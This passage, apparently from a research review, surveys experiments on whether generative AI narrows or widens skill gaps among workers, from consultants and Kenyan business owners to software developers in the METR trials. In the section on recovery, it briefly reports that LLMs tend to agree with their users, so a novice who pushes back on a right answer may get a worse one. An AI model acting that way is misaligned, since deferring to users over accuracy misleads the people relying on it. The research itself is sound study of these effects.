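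Employers could not see who had used the button, and they soon trusted good letters less. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs on the site, rose by 22%. Weaker writers had caught up on a skill that now helped them much less, and newcomers without a work history may have ended up worse off.

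Most people sent the AI's letter almost unchanged, but those who had written well before using the tool spent longer editing it. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. Cui and colleagues compared letters by the same person, so differences in talent do not explain the link. But people may spend longer editing letters for jobs that suit them, which they would have been more likely to get anyway.

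### A business problem that needs no special knowledge

Companies choose whom they hire, so their staff differ less in education than the public does. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues recruited their Argentine participants outside firms. Their GPT-4.1 assistant closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated participants. Less educated participants with the assistant also did far better than more educated participants without it.

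People got better at diagnosing the problem as well as at writing. The task was to find out why a business was in trouble, and the share who identified the root cause rose from 50% to 84% among less educated people and from 65% to 88% among the more educated. The gap between the two groups narrowed about equally in scores for content and for writing.

A ceiling on scores could have produced the same pattern, so Cruces and colleagues looked at how the scores were distributed. With the assistant, about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10, so most people in both groups had room to do better. The more educated people who scored that high might have gained slightly more on a harder task, but that could explain only a small part of the difference between the groups.

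The researchers also recorded all 471 conversations with the assistant and had an LLM classify them. The two education groups used the assistant about equally heavily. People sent almost three messages on average, asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task, and told the assistant to draft the reply in two thirds of cases. The more educated were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to work through the task in a structured way. The less educated were 10 points more likely to paste in the AI's entire text.

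These differences are small, which fits with the gap having nearly closed. But Cruces and colleagues' measures of how people used the assistant account for about 49% of the variation in scores among those who used it. Most of that variation must lie within the education groups, since the groups used the assistant so similarly. Some people with little schooling used it well, and some graduates used it badly. These figures are correlations, so they do not show that a more specific prompt would have raised anyone's score.

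The levelling did not clearly carry over to the follow-up questions, which people answered without the assistant. Among people who had never had the assistant, the more educated scored 0.300 SD higher than the less educated. Among those who had, the gap was 0.200 SD, but this narrowing was too small to distinguish from chance.

Cruces and colleagues then split everyone with access to the assistant by how much of the task they had asked it about and how long they had spent. People who asked about much of the task and worked for longer than most scored 0.732 SD on the follow-up. Those who asked just as much but finished quickly scored 0.065 SD, hardly better than less educated people who had never had the assistant. The two groups had written about equally good emails in the original task (1.878 and 1.972 SD), so the emails alone did not show who understood the problem. People chose how long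 to spend, so the gap may partly reflect conscientiousness, although it held up after adjusting for education, age and work experience.

Years of schooling are a proxy for skill only when they predict how well people do without AI, as they did in Argentina. In a British experiment by Matthias Haslberger and colleagues, which Cruces and colleagues cite, people with more education did no better on the tasks without AI, so there was no gap between education groups for AI to close.

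### Work beyond a person's training

The trials so far gave people work they could more or less do already. Brosch and colleagues asked whether AI lets people do work they have never learned to do. They tested 673 apprentices in their final year of training as IT specialists at twelve vocational schools across Germany. *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), the team's preregistered plan, scheduled the fieldwork for October to December 2025, with 20 minutes for each task and access to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through ChatGPT. The control group worked without the internet, as apprentices do in their real examinations.

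Each apprentice did one task at the level of the final examination and two designed to go beyond the curriculum, modelled on the work of newly hired software or network engineers. Examples in *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte*, a press release from Germany's federal institute for vocational training (BIBB), include designing an algorithm to predict purchases and planning a company's move to cloud computing.

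Apprentices with ChatGPT earned 44 percentage points more of the available marks on the easiest task and 26 to 31 points more on the two harder ones. Across the three tasks, scores roughly doubled. Part of the gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have left a task blank, but those who handed something in also scored higher with ChatGPT. After each task, apprentices answered four questions about it without help, and the ChatGPT group understood the material at least as well as the control group.

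The largest gain was on the task within the curriculum. Brosch and colleagues consider this consistent with other evidence that AI helps most when people already know the field, which would favour amplification. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed in many ways besides familiarity. Gains also tended to be larger on tasks where the control group did badly, which suggests the opposite of amplification.

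Apprentices with higher school qualifications gained neither systematically more nor less than the rest, so there was no sign that AI levelled or amplified differences in schooling. Apprentices who rated their own AI skills above the median generally gained more. Self-ratings on using AI effectively, such as writing a useful request or spotting errors in an answer, predicted gains better than self-ratings on understanding how the technology works. This is amplification of skill in using AI, but that skill was self-rated. Only 16% of the apprentices reported that their school taught them to use AI, while 84% used it there.

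That trial included no engineers, so nobody can say how far the apprentices closed the gap to them. A trial at Boston Consulting Group did include experts. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data science tasks outside their skills, some of them with ChatGPT and training in how to use it. The researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT beat those without it on all three tasks, but they did not reach the level of the firm's data scientists.

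### What the studies have in common

Less skilled workers have gained more in many settings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory experiments, which isolate a cause under controlled conditions, from field experiments, which show how people behave at work. Weaker workers gained more in both the Argentine experiment and Alibaba's support chats, so artificial tasks are unlikely to explain the result. The Boston Consulting Group trial with GPT-4 and early trials of a coding assistant had similar results. The models in these studies ranged from one older than GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, so the pattern has persisted as models improved, at least on work of this kind.

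In each case somebody else had decided what to do. The customer stated the complaint, the boss emailed the questions, and the task came from an examination paper. In the invented job described earlier, output was planning skill times execution skill. In these studies everyone worked from the same plan, written by a competent person, so the results measured execution, which AI does well. A novice who would have chosen the wrong problem or described it badly had no opportunity to do so. Goedecke argues that the hard part is saying exactly what one wants, and the experimenters had already done that part for the participants.

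The model also had most of the answer already. Alibaba trained its assistant on the site's own support chats, where workers follow standard procedures, and the Argentine assistant came with the business report preloaded. Under those conditions, a beginner mainly needs to ask the assistant. When Wiles and colleagues picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve alone, novices still improved, but the experts stayed ahead. The customer-support and Argentine studies did not score the AI alone, so we can't tell from them whether users added anything to its answers.

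Few of the people these studies counted as skilled were highly skilled. Alibaba's strongest workers had been in the job for less than a year, and "more educated" in Argentina meant having finished at least half of a further degree. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond included veterans and found that they benefited least, but support-desk veterans still answer questions that other people have answered before. None of the studies includes anyone like Matt Perry, the creator of Motion.

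On set tasks with known answers, LLMs help people without skill a great deal, often more than they help anyone else. This evidence rules out the simplest form of the force multiplier view, that LLMs do little for them. Comeau and Willison make a different claim, about people who choose their own projects, work on them for weeks and have to deal with any faults afterwards. Such people have to plan as well as execute, and an early mistake in the plan can spoil everything that follows, whereas this cannot happen in a 20-minute task with one correct diagnosis.

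## When do skilled workers gain more, and why?

Most early trials gave people work that AI did well. The Boston Consulting Group trial also tested work that AI did badly. About half of its 758 consultants did tasks that suited GPT-4, and the rest worked on a problem that GPT-4 got wrong. All of them first did a similar task without AI and were then randomly assigned to the three groups described earlier: no AI, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with a prompting overview. They used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, although the study did not appear in a journal until March 2026.

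### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The 385 consultants with the suitable tasks had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer up to 18 questions, from first ideas to a press release. According to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more questions, worked about 25% faster and scored about 32% higher with human graders. Product design students with experience of footwear marked the answers again and found a larger gain, so the original graders were probably not just impressed by fluent text.

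HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the weaker half of these consultants gained 31% and the stronger half 11%. Some of that difference is probably regression to the mean, because the figures compare consultants with their own earlier scores and the journal article doesn't show the same split for consultants without GPT-4.

The spread of marks also raises doubts about levelling. The standard deviation was 0.45 points among consultants without AI, 0.61 among those with GPT-4 and 0.52 among those who also had the prompting overview. If GPT-4 had only raised weaker consultants to the level of stronger ones, the marks should have been closer together. It may have closed the gaps that the first task measured while creating others, for instance between people who used it well and people who didn't.

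The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers had tested the case to make sure that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion even with all the documents. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to pick the right brand than those without it.

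The researchers call the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly a "jagged technological frontier" because it doesn't match how hard people find the tasks. They designed the shoe tasks and the brand case to be about equally difficult for a consultant, but the two fell on opposite sides of the boundary.

The consultants had good reason to be careful, because the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus and supervisors heard about the top 20%. They also knew this kind of problem, since the firm uses similar cases in job interviews. But nothing about the case showed that GPT-4 would fail at it. GPT-4 was good at writing persuasively, which was another part of the assignment. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent than wrong ones written without it.

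Learning how to prompt didn't help consultants recognize GPT-4's limits, and may have made things worse. Those given a prompting overview were right less often than those who had only GPT-4, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They also spent the least time on the case, 26 minutes, compared with 31 for those with GPT-4 alone and 38 for those without AI. The overview may have led them to trust GPT-4 more without teaching them when it was likely to be wrong.

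An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, writes that less skilled consultants fell for GPT-4's mistake more often. The force multiplier view predicts this result, but the journal article doesn't report it. The article reports that consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to pick the right brand, and that those who had solved the earlier case were about 11 points more likely to. Both figures combine people with and without AI, so they show that skill helped people solve the case, but not that it protected them from GPT-4's mistake.

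The trial included only one task of this kind, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it, so the trial can't show how often AI misleads people at work. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a current one might well find the clue in the interview notes.

### Small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI as a business adviser for 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafes. The typical owner was 26, had a degree and had run the business for a year. A random half got an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp about anything. It replied to each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard business training guide, which almost nobody seems to have used, since only one owner mentioned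 it when describing changes to their business.

The trial ran from May to November 2023, and the researchers repeatedly asked the owners about their revenue and profits. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been performing above the median with those below it. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered the weaker half's performance by nearly 10% and may have raised the stronger half's by over 15%.

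This is a harsher kind of amplification than most people mean when they call AI a force multiplier, because the weaker owners ended up worse off. If a weaker business earned 100 and a stronger one 200 beforehand, a 10% loss and a 15% gain would take them to 90 and 230, widening the gap from 100 to 140.

The weaker half's loss is more certain than the stronger half's gain. In the 2024 version, the effect on the weaker half was −0.09 SD, and the data were compatible with effects from −0.15 to −0.03. The effect on the stronger half was +0.19 SD, but the data were compatible with effects from −0.02 to 0.38, including zero.

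Otis and colleagues had all 4,810 messages the owners sent and the assistant's replies, so they could look for where the two halves diverged. Both halves used the assistant about equally often and asked about similar things. The researchers trained a program to predict which half an owner belonged to from the owner's messages, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The same test on the assistant's replies gave 48%.

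The owners diverged when they chose what to do. When asked what they had changed in their business, 39% of the weaker half without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the figure was about 12 points higher among those with it. Discounts and advertising sound sensible for any shop, but they cut income or add costs unless they bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, written by the research team for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cafe that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

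The team concludes that the stronger owners had better judgement. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it afterwards from survey answers and never tested judgement directly. Stronger owners also had more money to spend on ideas such as gaming accessories, and could better afford for an idea to fail. Skill at using AI looks like a weaker explanation, because about 80% of the owners had never used a tool like ChatGPT, and those who had used ChatGPT gained neither more nor less than the rest.

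### Outlines and articles at IG Group

In Kenya, the researchers compared more and less successful people in the same line of work. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) instead compared people from different occupations doing work that belongs to one of them. The 2024 experiment involved 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading company. Twelve were web analysts who regularly wrote investing articles for the company's site, 26 were marketing specialists who didn't write articles but understood the analysts' work, and 40 were software developers and data scientists.

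Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports average scores from an experiment in which everyone planned and then wrote an article. The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's own AI tools, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

| | Writers | Marketing specialists | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
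| Plan, with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article, with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | about 3.4 |

AI clearly narrowed the gap in planning, adding 0.30 points to the writers' scores and more than one point to everyone else's. In writing, AI brought the marketing specialists level with the writers, but the technologists scored about 3.4 with or without it.

Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI stops closing the gap. The marks show that AI failed to close the gap in writing between technologists and writers. They don't show whether AI widened it, because Harvard Business Review doesn't give the writers' marks without AI. Only 12 writers took part, and some of them worked without AI, so each average for writers is based on a handful of people.

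The technologists did gain something. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that participants took 22 minutes on average to write with AI and 87 without it. If the technologists saved as much time as the rest, they wrote equally good articles in a quarter of the time. A company that only needs passable articles would count that as a large gain for unskilled writers.

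Interviews afterwards suggested that quality didn't improve because technologists judged the AI's drafts as they would judge technical documentation (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026, *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*). They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, shortened articles below the length that search engines favour, and removed calls to action. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". According to Harvard Business Review, many other technologists pasted in what the AI wrote. If editing made the drafts worse, the technologists who left them alone may have done better, but nobody scored the unedited AI drafts.

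In the invented job described earlier, AI took over the making first and left the planning to people. At IG the order was reversed, because the plan followed a template of headings, keywords and main points, which made it the easier part to hand over. That kind of planning is quite different from deciding what a business should do next, as the Kenyan owners had to.

### Skill with AI rather than with the subject

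Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a result that fits the force multiplier view less well. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how LLMs work by studying for at least three hours a day for three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except an LLM. They all then took a multiple-choice exam and could bring a page of notes.

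The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%. Students with better grades or higher scores on an earlier test of the subject gained no more from ChatGPT than other students. The students who gained more had what Anand and Idan call AI Interaction Competence, the skill of asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining them over several turns. Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill.

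If this is right, AI amplifies skill, but that skill may be in using AI rather than in the profession itself. A newcomer who works well with AI could gain more than a veteran who doesn't. Comeau and Goedecke would expect the veteran to gain more, since they think command of the subject is what matters.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Anand and Idan are inconsistent about how they measured AI-use skill. In describing the survey, they list it among the things students rated in themselves, but in their results section they say they did not ask students to rate it and inferred it from behaviour. The study is also meant to separate AI-use skill from knowledge of the subject, but the exam was about LLMs. People who use LLMs well probably know more about them, so some of the "AI-use skill" may have been subject knowledge.

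The trial found no effect of grades or prior knowledge, but this is also weak evidence because it was small for detecting differences in gains. Anand and Idan's exploratory analysis suggests that students who started with very little knowledge got no clear benefit from ChatGPT, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask. Twenty students dropped out of the group without LLMs and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the time of the exam. The exam tested what students had learned, whereas the consultants and the Kenyan owners were judged on the results of their work.

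The IG experiment suggests the opposite. Candelon and Bojinov write that the technologists were "highly capable with AI tools" and still did worse because they lacked marketing fundamentals. They don't mention testing the technologists' AI skills, so this may only be an impression of what software developers are usually like. The two studies could both be right. Students learning from ChatGPT can ask it to explain anything they don't follow, and those who are good at asking questions will learn a lot. The technologists had to produce a finished article, and the data scientist who added "random stuff" admitted not fully understanding what the AI was doing.

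### Complexity, ambiguity and judgement

An attributes these conflicting results to task complexity. On routine work, AI lifts novices to a level of competence that experts already have, while on complex work it produces raw material that only an expert can direct and correct. An bases this on a reading of earlier research and informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a Beijing software company, and describes the observations as a source of hypotheses rather than a test.

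del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, give complexity a more exact definition. They rate a task on the knowledge it requires, the clarity of its goal, how far its parts depend on each other, and how much context it needs, and they call it complex if it is demanding on at least three of these. In the experiments they reviewed, novices tended to gain more on simple tasks. On complex tasks the evidence was mixed, with weaker workers gaining more in some studies and stronger workers in others. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, which may be why levelling looked like the general rule for so long.

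Simple tasks do seem to favour novices, but complexity doesn't predict what happens on other tasks. The consulting trial is the clearest problem for An's explanation, because the researchers matched the two assignments for difficulty, yet GPT-4 helped with one and hurt with the other. An could reply that the shoe tasks were routine, since similar plans are common in the text that GPT-4 learned from. But if "routine" means whatever AI does well, the explanation can't be wrong and so doesn't explain much.

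Task ambiguity explains the results a little better. The Kenya study argues that AI evens out skill differences on narrow, well-defined tasks but rewards judgement when problems are "broad and fuzzy". This fits the results from Kenya and from IG, where the plan followed a template and the article didn't. It fits the consulting trial badly. GPT-4 helped nearly everyone invent a shoe, a task with no single right answer, but led people away from the one right answer in the brand case.

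Dang and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Verified, not generated* that who gains depends on who has to check the AI's output. They call the expertise needed for checking the "judgement burden". If someone has checked the output before it reaches users, or the AI is reliable enough on that task, weaker users get good material that they couldn't have produced. If users must check it themselves, the gains go to those who already know enough to do so.

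An example with invented numbers shows how this produces both patterns. Suppose acting on a good suggestion gains 10 points and acting on a bad one loses 10. A novice can't tell them apart and follows them all. An expert follows only the good ones but would have thought of half of those anyway, so only the other half add anything. If a share q of the suggestions is good, the novice gains an average of 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, points per suggestion, and the expert gains 5q.

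| Share of suggestions that are good | Novice's average gain | Expert's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +9.0 | +4.8 |
| 80% | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| 67% | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| 50% | 0 | +2.5 |
| 40% | −2.0 | +2.0 |

When more than two thirds of the suggestions are good, the novice gains more than the expert, so AI narrows the skill gap. Below that, the expert gains more and AI widens the gap. Below half, the novice would be better off without AI. The two-thirds threshold drops when the expert already knows more, because AI then helps them less. If the expert would have thought of 90% of the good suggestions anyway, the threshold is about 53%.

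The table's top rows resemble the customer-support studies, where the suggestions were mostly good enough to send, and the bottom row resembles the Kenya study. At IG, the plans were usable as they stood, while the articles needed someone who could tell which lines to keep. In the shoe tasks, straightforward prompts already gave good answers. The brand case fits less well because the table assumes that experts always spot a bad suggestion. Many of these consultants didn't, though they were elite professionals working in their own field, and an expert who can't see the error loses as much as a novice.

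Anand and Idan's students fit Dang and Nguyen's explanation only partly. They had to check ChatGPT's answers themselves, so those who knew the subject should have gained more, but they didn't. One group of beginners got a roadmap of what to study and in what order, as well as ChatGPT. They averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and the roadmap seemed to give the most help to those who were worst at using AI. These effects were only weakly significant, but they are what the explanation predicts when somebody else supplies part of the judgement. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

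Dang and Nguyen also tested their idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, a lecturer used NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user uploads, to make podcasts, question-and-answer lists and study guides for half of the course. A tutor checked everything before students saw it. They compared marks on the two halves of the exam with the previous year's students' marks, when no such material was available. The material was associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of that came from the weakest fifth of students.

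This fits the prediction that checked material helps weaker students most, but it isn't a strong test. No group received the same material unchecked, so the extra podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students even without checking. Marks on the treated half rose by only 0.73, and most of the estimated gain came from a fall in marks on the other half. Students may have moved revision time to the half with better materials.

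Of these explanations, the judgement burden accounts for the most results. But Dang and Nguyen proposed it after most of those results were known, so it needs a trial that randomly varies who does the checking and measures the gains of strong and weak users separately. The explanation also implies that who gains more will change as models improve. A larger share of each new model's suggestions is good, which tends to narrow the gap between strong and weak users on familiar tasks. An expects amplification to shift at the same time to the harder tasks that people start giving to AI.

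### What a skilled user does

A skilled user might gain more by specifying the task better, choosing better among the AI's suggestions, catching its errors, recovering when it goes wrong, or declining to use it. The evidence for these explanations is very uneven.

These studies offer surprisingly little support for specifying, the skill that gets the most attention in advice on prompting. The stronger and weaker Kenyan owners asked such similar questions that a program couldn't tell which group had written them. But Otis and colleagues had already told the assistant what kind of businesses it was advising, so they had done some of the specifying for the owners, as researchers do in most trials. By contrast, An describes colleagues whose well-placed hint redirected an LLM in seconds, while a novice's vague request sent the same model on a long, fruitless search.

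The best-supported explanation is that skilled workers choose better among the AI's suggestions, since this is where the Kenyan owners differed. The average owner with the assistant received nearly two dozen suggestions, more than any business could try properly. To choose well, an owner needed information the assistant didn't have, such as how often the power fails on that street or what customers do while they wait for a car. An owner could have this domain expertise without any special skill with AI.

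Detecting errors takes a different kind of knowledge. To notice that the interview notes contradicted the spreadsheet, the consultants had to read the notes closely themselves. Consultants with GPT-4 spent less time on the case, so some of them probably never read the notes closely enough. At IG, the technologists saw errors where there were none and removed the parts that made the articles effective, so checking can also do harm when the person checking knows too little.

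No trial here measured recovery directly. An suggests that it might matter a great deal because LLMs tend to agree with the people using them. An expert who pushes back on a wrong answer gets a better one, but a novice who pushes back on a right answer may get a worse one and then feel more confident in it. Comeau's forum poster spent three hours prompting and recovered only after they stopped using the AI, when they fixed the fault by changing one line.

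On the brand case, consultants who worked without GPT-4 did much better than those who had it, so many of those with access would have been better off not using it. Nothing required them to rely on it, yet 97.6% of the consultants with access across both assignments used it at least once. Deciding when not to use a model takes AI-use skill, to know what that model gets wrong, and domain expertise, to see how the problem at hand differs from the ones it gets right. Knowledge of what a model gets wrong goes out of date with each new model.

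## What do studies of software developers show?

Software developers make the force multiplier claim more often than most people, and their work leaves unusually detailed records. Many store their code on GitHub, a website with over 180 million developers. They save each set of related changes as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. From time to time, the project's owners package the code as a numbered release for other people to use. Researchers can count commits, pull requests and releases, but these counts don't measure value, since a developer can split one change into three commits without producing any more.

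The studies disagree, partly because the tools changed while the research was under way. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, divide the tools into three generations. Autocomplete arrived in June 2022 with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. From early 2025, interactive agents such as Claude Code could edit several files, run the program and fix errors while the developer watched. Autonomous agents followed in May 2025, allowing a developer to assign a task and review the finished work later.

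### Autocomplete

Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers before the rest got it. Eastwood reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments, and that a team including two Microsoft researchers analysed the data. The resulting paper, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, covers 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers were more likely to use it and also gained more from it.

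The average gain is imprecise. Its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a gain of about 6% to 46%, and the results varied between the three experiments. A difference between junior and senior developers is harder to detect than an average effect, so the finding that juniors gained more must be even less certain.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found something closer to the opposite at Google. In the summer of 2024, they randomly assigned 96 engineers to do one complex task with or without three AI features. AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more hours a day coding were faster with AI. The two results can both be true, because senior engineers often spend their days in meetings and so may code for fewer hours than junior ones.

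The main evidence against levelling comes from a much larger study without random assignment. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the code on GitHub was written by AI and examined whether people who used more AI produced more. They collected over 30 million open-source Python commits made by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024.

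To train a program to tell AI-written code from human-written code, the researchers needed examples of both. They took functions (small self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable LLMs existed. One LLM described each function in English, and a second LLM wrote a new function from that description. Given one human function and one AI function, the trained program would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

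By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that going from no AI-written code to 29% raises a developer's commits by 3.6%. They estimate a 6.2% increase for senior developers and found no statistically significant gain for people early in their careers. "Beginners hardly benefit at all", Daniotti said in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026). Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%.

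The senior developers also began combining software libraries in ways that were new to them. Libraries are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or querying databases, so the new combinations suggest that AI helped experienced people move into unfamiliar kinds of work. Daniotti and colleagues think that seniors gain more because they understand AI's code and spot its mistakes more quickly, but the researchers did not test this explanation or measure the quality of the code.

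### Why the trial and the GitHub data differ

The companies assigned Copilot at random, while Daniotti and colleagues compared the same person when they used more AI and when they used less. The second method removes the effect of talent, which stays roughly constant, but not the effect of other things that changed at the same time. A senior developer might turn to AI at the start of a busy new project and would have made more commits that quarter anyway. A beginner might turn to AI when stuck, in a quarter when they get little done. These habits would make AI look better for seniors than for beginners even if it helped them equally.

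The measured link between AI and output also weakens if the program mistakes some human code for AI code and some AI code for human code. Daniotti and colleagues say their estimates rise substantially when they correct for these errors, which may explain why 3.6% is so far below the 26% found at the companies. The errors wouldn't explain why beginners gained less than seniors, unless the program made more mistakes with beginners' code.

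The two studies also looked at different work. Company developers usually get their tasks from a manager or a shared list and have colleagues check the result, while open-source contributors mostly choose their own tasks. The trials described earlier suggest that AI helps less skilled people most when somebody else has set the task, so juniors could have gained at Microsoft but not on GitHub. The studies also measured experience differently. Daniotti and colleagues counted years of activity on GitHub, which is a poor measure of how well a person knows a particular project.

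The randomised result deserves more weight for developers in companies using autocomplete, because changes in workload can't explain it. The GitHub study is better evidence of how much the tools changed ordinary work over several years.

Some of the disagreement may also come from whether gains are measured in percentages or in absolute numbers. Demirer and colleagues followed people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. They matched each subscriber with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier, before Copilot was available. Copilot raised commits by 36% on average, with a gain of 85% for the least active quarter of developers and 21% for the most active quarter. In percentage terms, it appears to narrow the gap between them.

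But the least active developers made about 0.9 commits a week beforehand and the most active about 24.4. They gained roughly 0.8 and 5 commits a week, respectively, so the gap between them widened from about 23.5 commits to about 28, which is amplification by the definitions used here. This conclusion is about activity rather than skill, because an expert who works mostly in private projects may hardly appear in GitHub's public data.

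### Experts in code they know well

A trial by the research organisation METR is the best-known evidence against the idea that AI helps experts most. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had each worked on a popular open-source project for about five years and had made 1,500 commits to it on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

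Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do on their own project, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. There were 246 tasks, averaging two hours. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the researchers paid developers $150 an hour.

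The developers defined their tasks before the random draw, so they couldn't look more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces. This makes time a better measure here than commits or lines of code.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

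The gap between belief and measurement matters beyond this trial because much of the case for the force multiplier view rests on experienced developers' reports of how much faster they have become. The 16 developers in this trial were similarly experienced and had just done the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

The researchers looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large and complicated. AI's suggestions were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors share.

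The developers slowed down more with AI on the tasks most familiar to them. If AI simply amplified expertise, it should have helped most on those tasks. The result fits Benzell and Myers's model better, since an AI that writes code less well than an expert has little to offer that expert. But the trial included no novices, so it can't show whether AI would have widened or narrowed the gap between novices and experts.

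Inexperience with the tool might also explain the slowdown. Willison (2025) suggested in a blog post about the trial that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than people expect. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor. A quarter of all the developers were faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience.

Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that developers in earlier trials had similar or less experience with their tools and still got faster, so inexperience can't explain why this trial had a different result. Over 90% of the developers in this trial had already used LLMs. Rush also noted that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful even if it had not improved. He agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use. One fast developer is too little evidence to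 show whether they do.

### Pooling the early studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025, nearly half of which tested Copilot. On average, AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

The effect varied widely by setting, from 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were not clearly different from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short, have clear instructions and start from an empty file. In one early experiment with Copilot, developers finished 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues point out that the task was to write a very basic web server. LLM training data probably includes many such servers.

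Maier and colleagues also compared studies of students, studies of experienced developers and mixed groups, and found no significant difference (p = 0.14). This is weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because with only 16 estimates split among three groups, they could have missed a large difference. The studies of experienced people also tended to use different tasks and tools from the studies of students. Only a comparison within one study, with everyone on the same task, avoids that problem.

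The average effect did not grow as newer studies came in, so Maier and colleagues suggested that better models might not drive productivity. But most of these studies tested autocomplete or early assistants, and few tested agents. Evidence from after 2025 suggests that better models do increase productivity.

### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among open-source developers. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new.

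The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The original 16 developers had taken 19% longer with AI, but only ten of them came back, and those ten may have been the ones who expected to do well, which could explain part of the change.

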